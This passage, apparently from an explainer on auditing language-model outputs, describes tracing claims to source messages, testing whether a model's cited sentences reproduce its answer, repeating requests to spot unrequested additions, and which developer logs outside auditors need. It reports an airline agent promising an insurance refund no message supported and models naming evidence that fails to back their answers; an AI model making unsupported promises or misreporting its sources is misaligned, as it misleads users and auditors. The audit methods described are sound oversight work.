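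Tang and colleagues tested Tokengeist on 685 conversations, mostly with customer-service agents. In one, an airline's agent promised a full refund from insurance. One-step tracing pointed to a message confirming the cancellation, which had no information about insurance. Tokengeist traced the promise to the customer's health reason for cancelling. Overall, one-step methods found 11% to 38% of the original sources, depending on the tracing model, while Tokengeist found 82% to 94%.

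Those percentages measure agreement with reference answers that language models wrote and people partly checked, so they don't prove that the agent used those messages. The tool is also better at finding the right message than the right words in it. Its main advantage for an outside auditor is that it needs only a transcript, so a small open model can trace a conversation that a closed commercial model produced.

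### Testing the evidence a model names

An auditor might ask the model which sentences its answer came from. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, describe a way to test the reply. They give a model only the sentences it named, ask the original question again and check whether the answer is the same. If it is, they call the sentences *verifiable provenance*.

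The paper tested this on five sets of 500 questions about documents such as scientific papers and legal contracts. The named sentences reproduced the answer in 65% of cases for GPT-4o mini, 74% for GPT-4o and 53% for Gemini 2 Flash. The paper says roughly half of the provenance failed, but these figures give failure rates of 26% to 47%, with an average of 36%. The models are old, and newer ones may do better.

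Lin and colleagues' remedy, BLIP, searches for a passage that passes the test. It divides the document into 20 blocks and ranks them by how relevant they seem to the question and answer. It then usually adds blocks in that order until the model gives the original answer. Finally, it deletes sentences for as long as the answer stays the same. The remaining passage was 3% to 11% of the document on average, and finding it took 1.1 to 1.4 times as much computation as answering the original question.

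BLIP searches until it finds a passage that reproduces the answer, but that passage may not support the answer. A model asked when a paper came out might find the right year in the paper's reference list, where it is the date of a different publication. The number 3 alone could reproduce the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If the original answer is wrong, the passage will reproduce the mistake. People still have to read the passages, but eight participants in a small study rated them 4.75 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 3.1 for passages from an ordinary search tool.

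To use this test on Hale's biography, an auditor would have to turn each claim into a question, such as "How long has Hale been a nurse?" It would also help to ask each question without any source sentences. If the model still answers "over ten years", it didn't need the sentence it named and probably produces that figure by default.

### Running the same request many times

An auditor can also run the same request several times and see which details change. If Hale has eight years' experience in one draft and twelve in the next, the request evidently didn't determine the number. Nobody has to judge what the request implies, and the test works on any model.

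The test fails when a detail stays the same, because the detail may be the model's default rather than something the user requested. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, all ten programs generated for a task behaved alike on 50.3% to 73.0% of the deliberately unclear tasks from the MBPP benchmark, depending on the model and the type of gap. Even with 25 programs per task, the share was 23.8% to 61.6%.

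For example, one MBPP task asks for the largest value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number of any kind, but the task's tests required the largest whole number. In 23% to 55% of the altered MBPP tasks, all ten programs behaved alike and were wrong. Without the tests, nobody could tell these tasks from ones where the model had consistently guessed right.

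More runs help less than one might expect. If all k runs agree, an auditor can be 95% sure that other versions have a probability of at most ε when

k = log(0.05) / log(1 − ε)

By this formula, ten matching runs rule out only alternatives that would appear more than about 26% of the time. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 runs. By the paper's estimate, doing this for the 378 MBPP tasks would cost more than $391 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with about $13 for ten runs of each.

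Some services may also store an answer and return it when they receive the same request again, which makes the model look more consistent than it is. The researchers reduced this risk by spreading their runs over several sessions and accounts.

If an auditor runs the same request several times, a fact that varies between drafts is probably an addition. A fact that stays the same could also be an addition, so it needs another test. For example, if the output calls a nurse "she" and the request didn't give the nurse's gender, the auditor could change "nurse" to "surgeon" and run the request again. If "she" becomes "he", the model based the pronoun on the job.

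### What a developer would have to log

An outside auditor can run traps and repeated requests through a public service, but needs the developer's records to check the marks on real users' drafts, and each record allows a different check.

| Record | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Everything the model received, including hidden instructions, earlier messages, files and search results | Decide which details have a basis |
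| Who or what wrote each message | Trace a claim to the user or back to the model |
| The output and its marks before anyone edited them | Calculate precision and recall |
| The exact model version and settings | Repeat the request, with or without one instruction |
| The probabilities of the output's tokens | Measure the effect of removing part of the request |
| The user's later corrections | Find additions that the judge missed |

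An auditor can easily overlook hidden instructions. If the company that runs the conference website has told the model to write in the third person, an auditor who sees only Hale's message will wrongly attribute the third person to the model's default style. The log should also include any rewritten version of the request, since an image generator, for example, may never receive the user's own words.

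For tests that repeat a request, the developer has to keep the old model available and turn off stored answers, as well as keep records. Saving the model's internal attention scores, which show how strongly it drew on each earlier word, would help with some of the tracing methods. Tang and colleagues point out that an agent can record these scores as it writes, so nobody has to recalculate them for its latest message.

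The auditor should choose which drafts to examine, preferably at random, and include drafts with no marks. If the developer supplied only marked drafts, the audit would miss every case where the model added something and marked nothing.

Complete logs contain private material, and Tang and colleagues warn that conversation records need access controls and limits on how long anyone keeps them. The developer could let auditors work on its own systems instead of sending them copies. If the auditor writes the requests, they don't contain anyone's private information, so the developer can share those logs in full. But the auditor can't use those logs to judge how well the model marks its additions for ordinary users.
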